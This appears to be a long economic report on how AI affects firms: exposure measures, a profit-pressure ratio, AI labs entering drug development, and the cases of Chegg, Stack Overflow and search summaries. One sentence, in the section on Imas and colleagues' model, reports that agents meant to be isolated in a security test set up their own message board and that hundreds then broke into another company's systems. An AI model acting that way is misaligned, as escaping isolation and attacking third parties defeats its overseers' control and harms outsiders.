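When AI improves rapidly, firms get less warning. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, covering more than 370 open problems. Kahn (2026) writes in *Welcome to the singularity* that this transformed the field overnight. A manager who found AI useless for a difficult task in spring may be wrong by autumn.

The same speed weakens the case for building early. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a study that classifies how organisations use AI, describes how applications that firms once had to build become products anyone can buy. A firm stays ahead only while it keeps inventing. According to the paper, imitation is likely to hurt small firms most, because the applications they can afford to build are also the easiest to copy. When better products go on sale, firms that built their own applications can at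 least drop them and move the staff to other work.

Fast improvement in AI supports the slogan's claim that firms should pay attention now, but it is also a reason against spending heavily on a system that will be for sale next year. A reorganisation that makes it easy to swap models would keep more of its value.

### An AI laboratory starts developing drugs

Power companies sold electricity to cotton mills but did not compete with them by weaving cloth. AI laboratories may be less willing to remain only suppliers, and the best-documented example is in the drug industry.

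*Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 16 September 2026) reported that the Danish drugmaker Novo would use Anthropic's Claude Science as part of its plan to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company". Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Anthropic, Novo's new supplier, had its own laboratory. In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced drug discovery programmes for rare childhood muscular dystrophies, alongside partnerships with six other organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb.

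Anthropic had also bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and took a treatment from an idea to mouse experiments in less than 18 months, with promising early results. *A "One-Person Drugmaker" Is Bought by Anthropic* (Liu Jia, 2026) reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that nine of the world's ten largest drugmakers are Anthropic customers and that each paid at least $100,000 in the past year. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, which makes software for managing drug development, in the same month.

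Anthropic is therefore both a supplier to the drug industry and a small competitor in it. It doesn't expect to be ready for human trials before the end of 2028, and those trials could fail. Someone at XtalPi, a Chinese company that designs drugs with AI, told Liu that the AI laboratories lack private experimental data and the facilities to make and test molecules. XtalPi sells both. Mithril has hired 11 laboratories, which suggests that a newcomer can solve part of this problem. Clinical trials and regulators are harder to avoid. Liu quotes Deloitte's 2025 estimate that bringing one drug to market costs $2.67 billion on average.

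If Ellis-Taitt (2026) is right, the companies in most immediate danger are specialist AI drug firms, which are already AI companies. She argues in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that large drugmakers can act on the early gains first, while the specialists have a short time to prove that they offer something the AI labs can't build or buy.

Software companies face a similar problem when their AI supplier is also a competitor. Long Yue's *Will Anthropic and OpenAI Stop Selling Businesses Their Most Advanced AI?* relays reporting by The Information that Anthropic's own applications now compete with Canva, a design company that is also its customer. Some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its best models for itself. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, and Cursor, which sells it to programmers, have begun training their own models. But selling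 access to models earns the AI labs billions of dollars, and Anthropic would risk an antitrust investigation if it cut off its competitors.

In theory, suppliers' entry into their customers' markets could go much further. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model in which AI makes it cheap for one firm to hold many different capabilities, until an economy of specialists suddenly gives way to a few large firms that operate across many industries. Entry by suppliers strengthens the claim that every firm must become an AI company where the customer's main asset is software or analysis, but it weakens the advice that usually follows, because a customer that rebuilds itself around one laboratory's model becomes more dependent on a possible rival.

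### Help with the reorganisation

Factories that adopted electric motors needed engineers to draw up new floor plans. Detroit Edison had to send some, and every factory needed some of its own. AI, unlike a motor, can do part of this work itself. Claude drafted a regulatory document for Enveda in four hours, a task that usually takes people about three months, and Tranbarger left Claude to run much of Mithril's administration, including contracts and logistics.

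This weakens the premise that incumbents who start late cannot catch up. If AI can map an old process, write the software for a new one and train the staff, a firm that starts in 2029 may need less time and fewer consultants than one that started in 2025. But the same help makes it cheaper to start a rival firm. Kahn cites an analysis of Census Bureau data that found a 20 percent rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the number of new firms with more people hardly changed. And AI could not have settled the disagreement among Cockshoot's directors over whose work the company would still need.

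### The case for AI-native firms

The most serious argument for the slogan is that many incumbents will fail even if every one of them can buy good AI. On this view, if AI comes to do most knowledge work, firms designed around it from the start, often called *AI-native*, will need fewer people and simpler procedures than any older firm that adopts AI tools.

Critics in China call half-hearted AI adoption "traditional firm plus AI". Xi Chunying (2026), in *The Real Danger in the AI Era*, compares it to putting a more powerful engine in an old machine. In Xi's example, a call centre cuts its staff from 100 to 60 and does the same work at lower cost, whereas an AI-native firm would give nearly all standard requests to AI agents and keep a few experts for difficult ones. Xi proposes asking whether anyone founding the company today, with AI as ordinary as electricity, would organise it in the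 same way.

That test is useful, but how much a bad result matters depends on what the company sells. A business that runs call centres for other companies could not survive long with 60 people if a newcomer needed only ten. A hotel chain could, because guests don't choose a hotel based on how efficient its call centre is.

Xi also acknowledges that incumbents have customers, factories, licences, years of transaction data, a trusted name and unwritten knowledge, such as a plant manager's twenty years of experience. AI firms often lack all of these. Xi thinks these assets also make incumbents slow to change, because the costs come at once and the benefits later. Even so, the essay recommends joint ventures and shared profits between old firms and AI firms, which is very different from predicting that one will replace the other.

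*Dream machine* (2026), a commentary on the creative industries, argues that the big film and games companies have perfected average work, which AI can most easily replace, and that AI-native studios "face only the upside". But one of its examples, Imaginae Studios, belongs to Fremantle, an established television producer. New studios can also run out of money, as most of the start-ups that rushed into car making presumably did.

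Some evidence suggests that new firms are doing unusually well. The payments company Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies founded through its incorporation service had more than doubled in 2026, and that its typical new customer earned 50 percent more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. These figures cover only firms that chose Stripe, many of them online businesses, and don't show whether the sales came from incumbents.

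Three economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind have worked out how replacement might happen. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which people and copies of an AI form competing firms. In their worked example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

Here L is the team's combined skill and c is its members' average ability to coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. The last term is the loss from having to keep more people informed and working towards the same goal. As long as c is below 1, that loss eventually outweighs the gain, and the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers. For people with a c of 0.75, the best size is six.

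Imas and colleagues use an example to explain how a group of people with different strengths can outperform an AI that is more capable than any one of them. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. Because a firm needs both skills, each worker alone has a combined skill of only 1.8, but a balanced team reaches 5. An AI that scores 4 at both tasks beats every individual worker but is less skilled than the team.

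In the next case, the AI's skill stays at 4 and only its coordination, c, improves, while a person and a copy of the AI cost the same. When c reaches about 0.85, firms made up entirely of AI become cheaper than human firms, and the number of coders and writers with jobs falls from twelve to zero at once. Buying AI tools would not have saved the human firms, because firms in the model can already mix people and AI in any combination. If c rises above 1, a single AI firm takes over any market that is large enough.

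Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts. They judge that AI agents still coordinate poorly, and cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs. That could change quickly. In July, during a security test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up their own message board without being asked, and some 700 of them went on to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do either.

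The model leaves out most of the strengths Xi lists for incumbents. Its firms consist only of people and machines, with no licences, brands or long-standing customers. It also makes no distinction between a newcomer and an old company that has replaced its staff with agents, so it can show which kind of organisation would win but not whether today's companies could become one. An AI-native rival would be most dangerous to an incumbent that sells only its employees' analysis, to customers who can easily leave. A hospital would still have its operating theatres, licence and nurses, and an AI-native competitor would have to acquire all three before it could treat anyone.

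## How far dependence on knowledge work should set a firm's urgency

Because AI works mainly on information, a more careful version of the slogan that every firm must become an AI company is that the more a firm depends on knowledge work, the sooner it should reorganise around AI. On this view, a call-centre company has to move before a builder does. The call-centre company spends most of its money on people who listen, talk and type, and its rivals could use AI to do most of that work more cheaply. The builder can take its time because it spends most of its money on land, materials and people on site.

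Basing a firm's urgency on its dependence on knowledge work is better than telling every firm to hurry. Researchers have estimated how much of nearly every job AI could do, but a firm with plenty of work that AI could do may still be in little danger. The danger also depends on how much of the savings competition forces firms to pass on to customers, and on how large a price cut the firm's profits can absorb.

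### How researchers measure task exposure

*Task exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Most published figures go back to a method that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues set out in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, an American government database that breaks about a thousand occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. They chose between three main labels:

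- E0: no, or only with a loss of quality.
- E1: yes, with a chatbot alone.
- E2: yes, but only with further software built on top of the model.

The usual score for an occupation counts E2 tasks at half weight:

exposure = share of tasks in E1 + ½ × share of tasks in E2

By this score, 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on the half weight given to E2. Using human ratings, Eloundou and colleagues put it at 3 percent when they counted only E1 and 49 percent when they counted E2 in full. Most of the exposure in 2023 therefore depended on software that nobody had written yet.

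Those scores describe the AI of early 2023, but researchers were still using them in 2026. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the same instructions, average exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6. Ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work.

The most recent index comes from Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. They asked seven AI models to rate each task against a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software, but cannot access a firm's internal data. The models received news and research about each task, and had to divide the task into steps and base the rating on the step that takes up most of the time. One version of the index adjusts the ratings towards what people use Claude for.

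In that version, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, since much of their work happens live and in person. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The share of American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5 was 23 percent, compared with 28 percent under the 2023 scores. But if software that doesn't exist yet counts for nothing, the new index puts more workers above 0.5 than the old one, 8.6 million compared with 5.5 million. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much such software should count. A firm can decide for its own case by asking whether a supplier already sells the software.

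Researchers at Anthropic built a measure based on what people already do with Claude. It counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's users do it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks it does with a person get half. In computer and mathematical jobs, there was scope for AI in 94 percent of tasks according to the 2023 scores, but the usage measure was 33 percent. The usage measure was zero for 30 percent of all workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

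Usage data also has gaps. If a lawyer uses a specialised legal service, that use doesn't appear in Claude's data. Claude's users also aren't typical workers, and correcting for this can change the results. When *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reweighted the data, an apparent link between higher exposure and lower employment shrank by almost nine-tenths, and the link between exposure and wages changed from negative to positive.

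*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares a new exposure measure with the 2023 scores and finds a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the correlation drops to about 0.4 among tasks that don't require physical work. The overall agreement is high mainly because both measures give physical work the lowest scores. The measures are therefore much more reliable for distinguishing a law firm from a roofing company than from an accounting firm.

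### From tasks to firms

To get a score for a firm, researchers average the scores of its occupations. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, weighted each occupation by its share of the firm's employees, which they took from LinkedIn and other online profiles. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) weights by payroll instead:

firm exposure = sum over occupations of (share of payroll × occupation's exposure)

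It uses payrolls from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so that the score doesn't reflect changes that firms had already made because of AI.

Weighting a firm's exposure by payroll instead of headcount can noticeably change the result. Suppose a small builder employs eight site workers on $50,000 each, with an exposure of 0.05, and two estimators on $100,000 each, with an exposure of 0.60. The firm's exposure is 0.16 by headcount but 0.23 by payroll, because the estimators earn a third of the wages. Payroll is the better weight for a question about costs.

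Large firms differ less in exposure than one might expect. Among the 2,518 listed American companies that Eisfeldt and colleagues scored, the average exposure was 35 percent, with 27 percent at the 10th percentile and 44 percent at the 90th. Even companies known for physical work employ accountants, buyers and marketing staff. Industry explained less than a third of the differences, so it is a rough guide at best to a firm's exposure.

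Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, found that a firm's exposure score depends more on how exposure is defined than on which firm is measured. The average listed company had about 17 percent of its workers' tasks exposed to a language model alone, and about 47 percent if the model was partly built into the software they used. For most firms, then, the score depends more on how far software suppliers have got in building models into their products than on who the firm employs.

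### A pressure ratio

An exposure score has no information about prices or profits. A simple ratio can add them:

R = (s × e × g × p) / m

- s is the cost of knowledge labour as a share of revenue.
- e is the share of that work that AI can do.
- g is the net saving on that share, after paying for the AI and for people to check its output.
- p is the *pass-through*, the part of the saving that competition hands to customers as lower prices.
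- m is the profit margin.

The product of the first three terms is the cost a rival could save, as a share of revenue. Multiplying by p turns the saving into a price cut. Dividing by m gives the fraction of its profit a firm would lose if it matched the price cut without changing how it works. At R = 1 the firm loses all its profit, and above 1 it makes a loss on the same sales. The ratio assumes the rivals have similar costs and the firm keeps its customers by matching the price.

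For a law firm that spends 60 percent of its revenue on knowledge labour, R might be 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.30 = 0.40. All the figures in the table are illustrative and don't come from real firms.

| Illustrative firm | s | e | g | Possible saving, share of revenue | m | R if p = 1 | R if p = 0.5 | R if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 12% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
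| Grocer | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.075 |
| Call-centre contractor | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.50 |

The law firm spends twelve times as much of its revenue on knowledge work as the grocer does, and AI can do more of that work. Yet the two face almost equal pressure because the grocer's profit margin is thin. For every dollar of profit, the law firm pays $2 for knowledge labour and the grocer pays $2.50. The call-centre contractor pays $7, and AI can also do more of the work, so its pressure is over six times as high. A manager who wants only one number should probably use knowledge pay per dollar of profit rather than knowledge pay as a share of costs.

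Two firms with a similar R may need different responses, because R measures what a firm risks by doing nothing, and a small reorganisation may be enough to avoid a large loss. The grocer's rivals can save only 0.75 percent of revenue, mostly in buying, accounts and head-office work. The grocer could match them by purchasing the same tools and using them sensibly, or save as much elsewhere, perhaps by throwing away less food. The law firm would have to change how it does work that costs 24 percent of its revenue.

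The law firm's margin may include the partners' pay, as profit does in many partnerships. Suppose that 20 of the 30 points of margin are pay for the partners' own legal work, and that AI can do the same share of that work as of the rest. Then s rises to 0.80, m falls to 0.10, and R is 1.6. The firm does not have to close at that level because its partners, unlike a grocer's suppliers, can accept lower incomes for a while. But the partners may leave for a rival that has adopted AI and pays better.

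The estimate of e matters just as much, and researchers disagree about it. If AI could do 80 percent of the law firm's knowledge work, R would double to 0.80. The call-centre contractor's R is above 1 if AI can do more than about 24 percent of its work, so its position is bad under most plausible estimates. The other two firms' R values, 0.40 and 0.375, are far too close to rank one firm above the other.

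### When competition is weak

The first column of results is based on the assumption that competition makes firms pass the entire saving on to customers. This is most likely where many firms sell nearly the same thing and buyers compare prices, as companies do when they put a call-centre contract out to tender. It is less likely where clients can't easily judge quality or dislike changing supplier.

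If the grocer's p is 0.9 and the law firm's is 0.3, the grocer's R is 0.34 and the law firm's is 0.12. The grocer is then under nearly three times the pressure, even though it depends far less on knowledge work. The contractor would need a p below about 0.4 to keep any profit.

When p is low, firms that adopt AI keep most of what they save. If p is 0.3, fees fall by 3.6 percent. A law firm that makes the full saving raises its margin from 30 to about 40 percent, while one that matches the lower fees without saving anything sees its margin fall to about 27 percent. The second firm has missed a good opportunity but isn't close to failing. Competition can also get stronger. A few law firms might keep the saving at first, then begin cutting fees once enough others have made it too.

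*AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a framework for judging software businesses, similarly considers who benefits from AI improvements. Under this framework, the improvements reduce the pressure on a company that can keep their value and increase it when the value goes mainly to customers, competitors or new entrants.

The ratio covers only *cost exposure*, which is how far AI could lower the costs of a firm and its rivals. It leaves out clients who stop hiring the law firm because they draft their own contracts with AI, and anything new that a firm might sell with AI's help.

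### What investors made of exposure

If dependence on knowledge work were mainly a danger, investors should have sold knowledge-heavy companies when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To see how investors reacted, Eisfeldt and colleagues used an AI model to score every O\*NET task by the 2023 method, combined the task scores into a score for each of their 2,518 companies, and sorted the companies into five groups by score. They then compared the groups' share returns from the release date to 14 December.

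Shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.44 percentage points a day more than those in the least exposed fifth, or nearly 5 percent over the two weeks. Among the largest companies, IBM was the most exposed, and the least exposed included Walmart, McDonald's, Starbucks and UPS. A boom in technology shares doesn't fully explain the gap, which remained when the researchers left out technology and professional-services companies, when they compared companies within the same industry, and when they allowed for companies that sold AI products.

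So, on average, exposure raised the value of existing firms relative to less exposed ones. Investors apparently expected p to be well below 1, with shareholders keeping much of the saving. The effect was stronger for companies with large stores of data. Eisfeldt and colleagues think this helps explain why investors didn't expect newcomers to compete the gains away, since such data is often specific to the firm that owns it. That would make the data a complementary asset, like Mergenthaler's typefaces.

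The saving seems to have come at least partly from labour. A standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure was associated with 8 percent fewer job advertisements after ChatGPT's release, and more exposed firms later reported larger increases in profit. Both effects were stronger where AI could do a job's core tasks rather than its supplementary ones. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, noted that analysts had raised their forecasts of these firms' earnings but not of their sales. This is what one would expect if firms cut costs without having to cut prices much.

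Investors can expect some exposed firms to lose even when exposed firms gain on average. In the first version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) reported that finance companies as a group lost value after the release, although the more exposed ones did much better than the less exposed. Among property and rental companies, the more exposed firms did significantly worse, and the researchers suggested that newcomers might displace them.

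Share prices over two weeks also reflect investors' guesses about the future, and in December 2022 investors were judging a far weaker chatbot than any on sale now. The study covered only listed companies, most of them much larger than a local law firm or plumbing contractor. It is good evidence against assuming by default that exposure puts a firm in danger, but it doesn't show which firms will still be open in ten years.

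Newer work on share prices makes task exposure look even less useful. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured actual AI use with data on 380 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from a service that routes requests to more than four hundred models. For each listed company, they estimated how closely its share price moved with the growth of AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. They then traced these movements to the occupations that companies in each industry employ.

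Borri and colleagues found that occupations heavy in persuading, instructing and dealing with people were associated with share prices that rose more as AI use grew, while those heavy in analysis were associated with prices that did worse. The usual exposure scores explained less than 2 percent of the differences between occupations. In the five days around major model releases, the shares most closely tied to AI use beat the least closely tied by 1.7 percent.

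This finding covers a different period and measures a different thing, so it doesn't contradict the earlier study outright. The service also handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, much of it by programmers. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that investors in 2026 see analytical work as a plain advantage. One possible reason is that the models became good enough at analysis for customers to buy less of it, in which case p would be higher than investors assumed in 2022.

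*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though it covers only 31 firms. It examines share prices around announcements in early 2026 about AI agents that could modernise old computer systems. Investors reacted differently to different firms connected with old technology, apparently depending on whether a firm's way of earning money stood to gain or lose from cheaper modernisation.

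Executives' reports give the knowledge-work rule modest support. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers. Their answers implied that AI had raised output per worker only slightly in 2025, by about 0.8 percent in finance and other highly skilled services and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The executives expected a gain of more than 2 percent in the highly skilled services in 2026. The gains were most closely associated with new products and better ways of reaching customers, which the pressure ratio omits, rather than with cost-cutting alone.

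### Exposure is not adoption

The most common objection to exposure scores is that they describe what AI could do, and a rival's ability to cut costs does no harm until the rival uses it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that only about 18 percent of American businesses used AI at all, according to a Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026. About a tenth of those businesses had used it to take over a task from an employee.

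The objection is right that a firm with an R of 2.5 isn't losing money today if none of its rivals has changed anything. But R describes what happens once they do, and in a market with open bidding, one or two rivals may be enough. A high score is a good reason to watch rivals' prices closely and have a plan ready. A firm with a low score can check much less often.

Scores also miss some uses. Mouchel and colleagues found that their adjusted index gave a zero to nearly a quarter of the tasks for which people used Claude. Most of these tasks included some drafting or record-keeping, but other work took up most of the time. For example, a nurse may use AI to write notes, which saves the hospital a little, but the hospital's score stays at zero because AI can't halve the time it takes to treat a patient.

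### Licences, liability and trust

A second objection is that law, medicine and finance have rules about who may do the work. The 2023 scores rate "authorize drug refills" as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Its researchers say AI is used less than it could be partly because of legal limits, special software and the need for a person to check the result. Clients may also want a person they trust to take responsibility, and a firm that is liable for mistakes has to pay someone to look for them.

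Checking costs money, so it lowers g. Suppose AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 60 percent, but the AI and the extra checking cost 20 percent of the original labour cost. The net saving is then 40 percent. If the law firm in the table had a g of 0.40 instead of 0.50, its R would fall from 0.40 to 0.32.

A licence protects a firm well against newcomers but only weakly against other licence holders. It can keep a software company from acting as a law firm, but a rival law firm has the same licence and can use AI for the research and drafting that come before a lawyer signs. The rules often require a licensed professional's signature without dictating how the work behind it is done. Licences would protect the whole trade only if the rules required people to do the work themselves, or if every firm were slow to adopt AI.

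### The steps that AI can't do

Speeding up some tasks often speeds up the whole job by much less, because the other tasks take as long as before. A surveyor who uses AI to write reports in minutes, for example, still has to drive to the house. If AI makes the steps that take up 60 percent of a process's time ten times faster and leaves the rest alone, the process still takes 46 percent of the original time. Even if those steps took no time, it would take 40 percent.

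The order of the steps matters too. Lund and colleagues describe work by Demirer and colleagues, who model a job as a chain in which AI does runs of neighbouring steps. Two ten-step processes would have the same exposure score if AI could do six of the steps in each. If the six steps are consecutive, a person hands the work over once and takes it back once. If they alternate with steps that need a person, somebody has to prepare and check the work repeatedly, and much of the saving disappears.

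A small firm with only one office worker can't cut its office staff by 40 percent. It saves money only if it can reduce that worker's paid hours, give her other useful work, or grow without hiring a second person.

These are reasons to set e or g lower than the scores suggest, at least for a firm that adds AI to its existing process. They are also reasons to redesign the process. A firm that rearranges the steps so that AI can do six in a row will save more than a rival that uses the same tools in the old order, much as mills gained more from electric motors once they could move the machines. The unautomated steps protect a firm only until a competitor finds a way to avoid them, though some, such as the surveyor's drive, are much harder to avoid than others.

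### If robots take on physical work

The last objection is that the rule may instead set too little urgency for firms that do physical work. The exposure scores rate most physical tasks at zero because they measure what a chatbot or an office agent can do. Industrial robots have already replaced some machinists, welders and people who move materials in factories. If AI makes robots able to work in less orderly places, a builder or grocer that looks safe in 2026 may not stay safe.

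A second set of terms can add physical labour to the ratio. Suppose the illustrative grocer also spends 8 percent of its revenue on shelf-stacking, cleaning and warehouse work, that robots could do a quarter of this work, and that using them would cut the cost of that quarter by 30 percent, after paying for the machines. This adds 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.30 / 0.02 = 0.30, and raises the grocer's R from 0.375 to 0.675. The grocer's thin margins make it sensitive to any change in costs, whether from software or machines.

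Firms would probably get more warning with robots than with AI services. A rival can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon, but it has to buy, install and maintain robots at each site, and the cost of the machines keeps g down. A builder doesn't need to reorganise now for a robot that can't yet work on an ordinary building site. It should redo the calculation when one that can comes on the market at a price its competitors can afford.

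## Firms whose product AI can supply directly

A builder whose competitors buy robots may have to cut its prices, but people will still need houses. Some firms could lose their customers altogether. *Revenue exposure* is the share of a firm's sales that customers could replace by using AI directly or by buying from an AI-based rival. A firm can have high revenue exposure and low cost exposure, or the reverse.

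A stock-photo library, which licenses ready-made pictures to advertisers and magazines, may employ only a few dozen office staff, so AI can't save it much. But its customers can now get a picture of a smiling dentist from an AI model instead. A hospital's billing and records departments do a lot of work that AI could speed up, but AI can't provide the hip replacements its patients need.

The pressure ratio assumes that a firm keeps its customers by matching its rivals' prices. If customers leave instead, the fraction of its profit that the firm loses is

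x × c / m

where x is the share of sales that customers take away, c is what the firm keeps from each dollar of sales after paying the costs that fall along with sales, and m is its profit margin. Suppose the photo library keeps 70 cents of each dollar after paying photographers and has a margin of 15 percent. If it loses 30 percent of its sales, the result is 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.15 = 1.4. A profit of $15 on every $100 of original sales becomes a loss of $6, and saving $5 on office work with AI would not be enough to make up for it.

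Revenue exposure is only an upper limit on x, because many customers who could replace a product never get round to it. It therefore matters how many have actually replaced it.

### Homework answers

Chegg, an American company, began by renting out textbooks and grew by selling homework help. Students usually paid between $15 and $20 a month to see worked answers to textbook problems. In the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT, Chegg's revenue was about $165 million. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $46.5 million, or 72 percent less, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Sales of academic services, mainly homework help, halved in a year, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million. Chegg expects revenue of no more than $40 million in the last quarter of 2026, down from $72.7 million a year earlier. In October 2025 it announced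 that it would cut 45 percent of its staff.

Some of Chegg's troubles predate ChatGPT. Its market value peaked at about $14 billion in early 2021, when students were studying at home, and had fallen by roughly three-quarters by November 2022, as students returned to class and growth stopped. The shares then lost nearly half their remaining value on one day in May 2023, after the company admitted that ChatGPT was keeping new customers away. By November 2025 the company was worth $96 million, according to StockStory (2025).

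Chegg's revenue was already falling by about 4 percent a year before ChatGPT. If that had continued, its sales would have been about $140 million in the third quarter of 2026, three times the actual figure. On this rough calculation, the earlier decline explains about a fifth of the fall. There seems to be no causal study of the rest, but there is no obvious cause of that size other than AI.

Chegg lost customers to AI in two ways. Some students asked a chatbot instead, and others never reached Chegg's website because Google answered their question on its results page. Chegg (2025) told investors that fewer visits had meant fewer subscribers and less advertising. Its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said that traffic from Google had dropped by 50 percent. Chegg had sued Google over its AI summaries earlier that year, so Chegg had a reason to stress this explanation.

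Chegg has nevertheless survived so far. It lost $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, much less than a year earlier, and had $43.6 million in cash and investments. In this report's terms, it is a severe case of shrinkage.

### Questions about code

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free. Its users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's (2026) year-by-year review of the site's database.

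This decline also began early. The number of questions fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period. But these counts leave out deleted questions. With those included, the number peaked at about 300,000 a month at the start of the pandemic, according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*. Newcomers had long complained about unfriendly moderators, and in one sample of 968 posts by new users, about half were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation.

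The best causal evidence covers only the first few months after ChatGPT's release. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect: its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 16 percent relative to the other sites, and the decline reached about 25 percent by the end of April 2023.

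For later years, we can only compare the number of questions with its earlier trend. If the number had kept falling at its average rate from 2016 to 2022, Stack Overflow would have received about 1.05 million questions in 2025. At the faster rate from 2020 to 2022, it would have received about 820,000. It actually received 109,000. The earlier trend therefore accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of the fall since 2022, and AI probably accounts for most of the rest.

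Not every forum lost much of its activity to chatbots. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) looked at communities on Reddit, a large discussion site, whose questions a chatbot could answer directly, and ruled out any decline larger than 3.4 percent relative to other communities in the six months after ChatGPT's release. People may go to Reddit partly for other people's opinions and company, whereas a programmer with a broken script mostly wants it fixed.

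The company that runs Stack Overflow did much better than the forum. The table shows PPC Land's count of questions for each calendar year beside the company's results for the financial year ending the following March, as reported by The Citizen.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions posted | 1,336,266 | 788,512 | 398,648 |
| Revenue, year to the following March | $94 million | $98 million | $115 million |
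| Trading loss, same year | $84 million | $57 million | $22 million |

Sales rose by 22 percent while questions fell by 70 percent. Programmers had never paid to ask questions, and the company earned much of its money from a private version of the site, which businesses use to store their own technical knowledge. It also began to license its archive to AI developers. Visitors could replace the public site much more easily than paying customers could replace what they bought. That may not last, because few new questions are coming in and the archive is getting old.

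Prosus, the Dutch technology group that bought Stack Overflow for $1.8 billion in 2021, has written off $1.18 billion of the site's value. The Citizen blames AI for the site's collapse, but Prosus booked more than two-thirds of the write-offs in its accounts up to March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, and attributed them to interest rates and the economy. For the following year, Prosus (2024) again cited the economy, along with lower growth expectations. Prosus evidently paid too much for the site, regardless of AI's later effects.

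### Websites that depend on search

Many publishers give away articles and earn money from advertisements beside them. If Google summarises the answer above its list of links, the reader may never visit the publisher's page. In May 2024 Google began showing such summaries, called AI Overviews, to all its American users.

In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen ran a randomised experiment on about 1,000 Americans, using a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from some of them. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary links per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a 38 percent reduction, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8 percent in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. Hiding the summaries did not make people search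 more often or feel less satisfied.

Summaries came up in 42 percent of searches, so the loss across all searches would be about 16 percent if the other searches lead to a similar number of clicks. A recipe site that gets 80 percent of its visitors from search would then lose about 13 percent of all its visitors, and a newspaper that gets 30 percent from search would lose about 5 percent. If every search that led to the recipe site produced a summary, the site would lose about 30 percent.

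Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a smaller effect on Wikipedia. They compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet introduced the summaries by default. During the rest of 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5 percent relative to the other versions. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect fell on American visits, those visits dropped by 12 to 14 percent.

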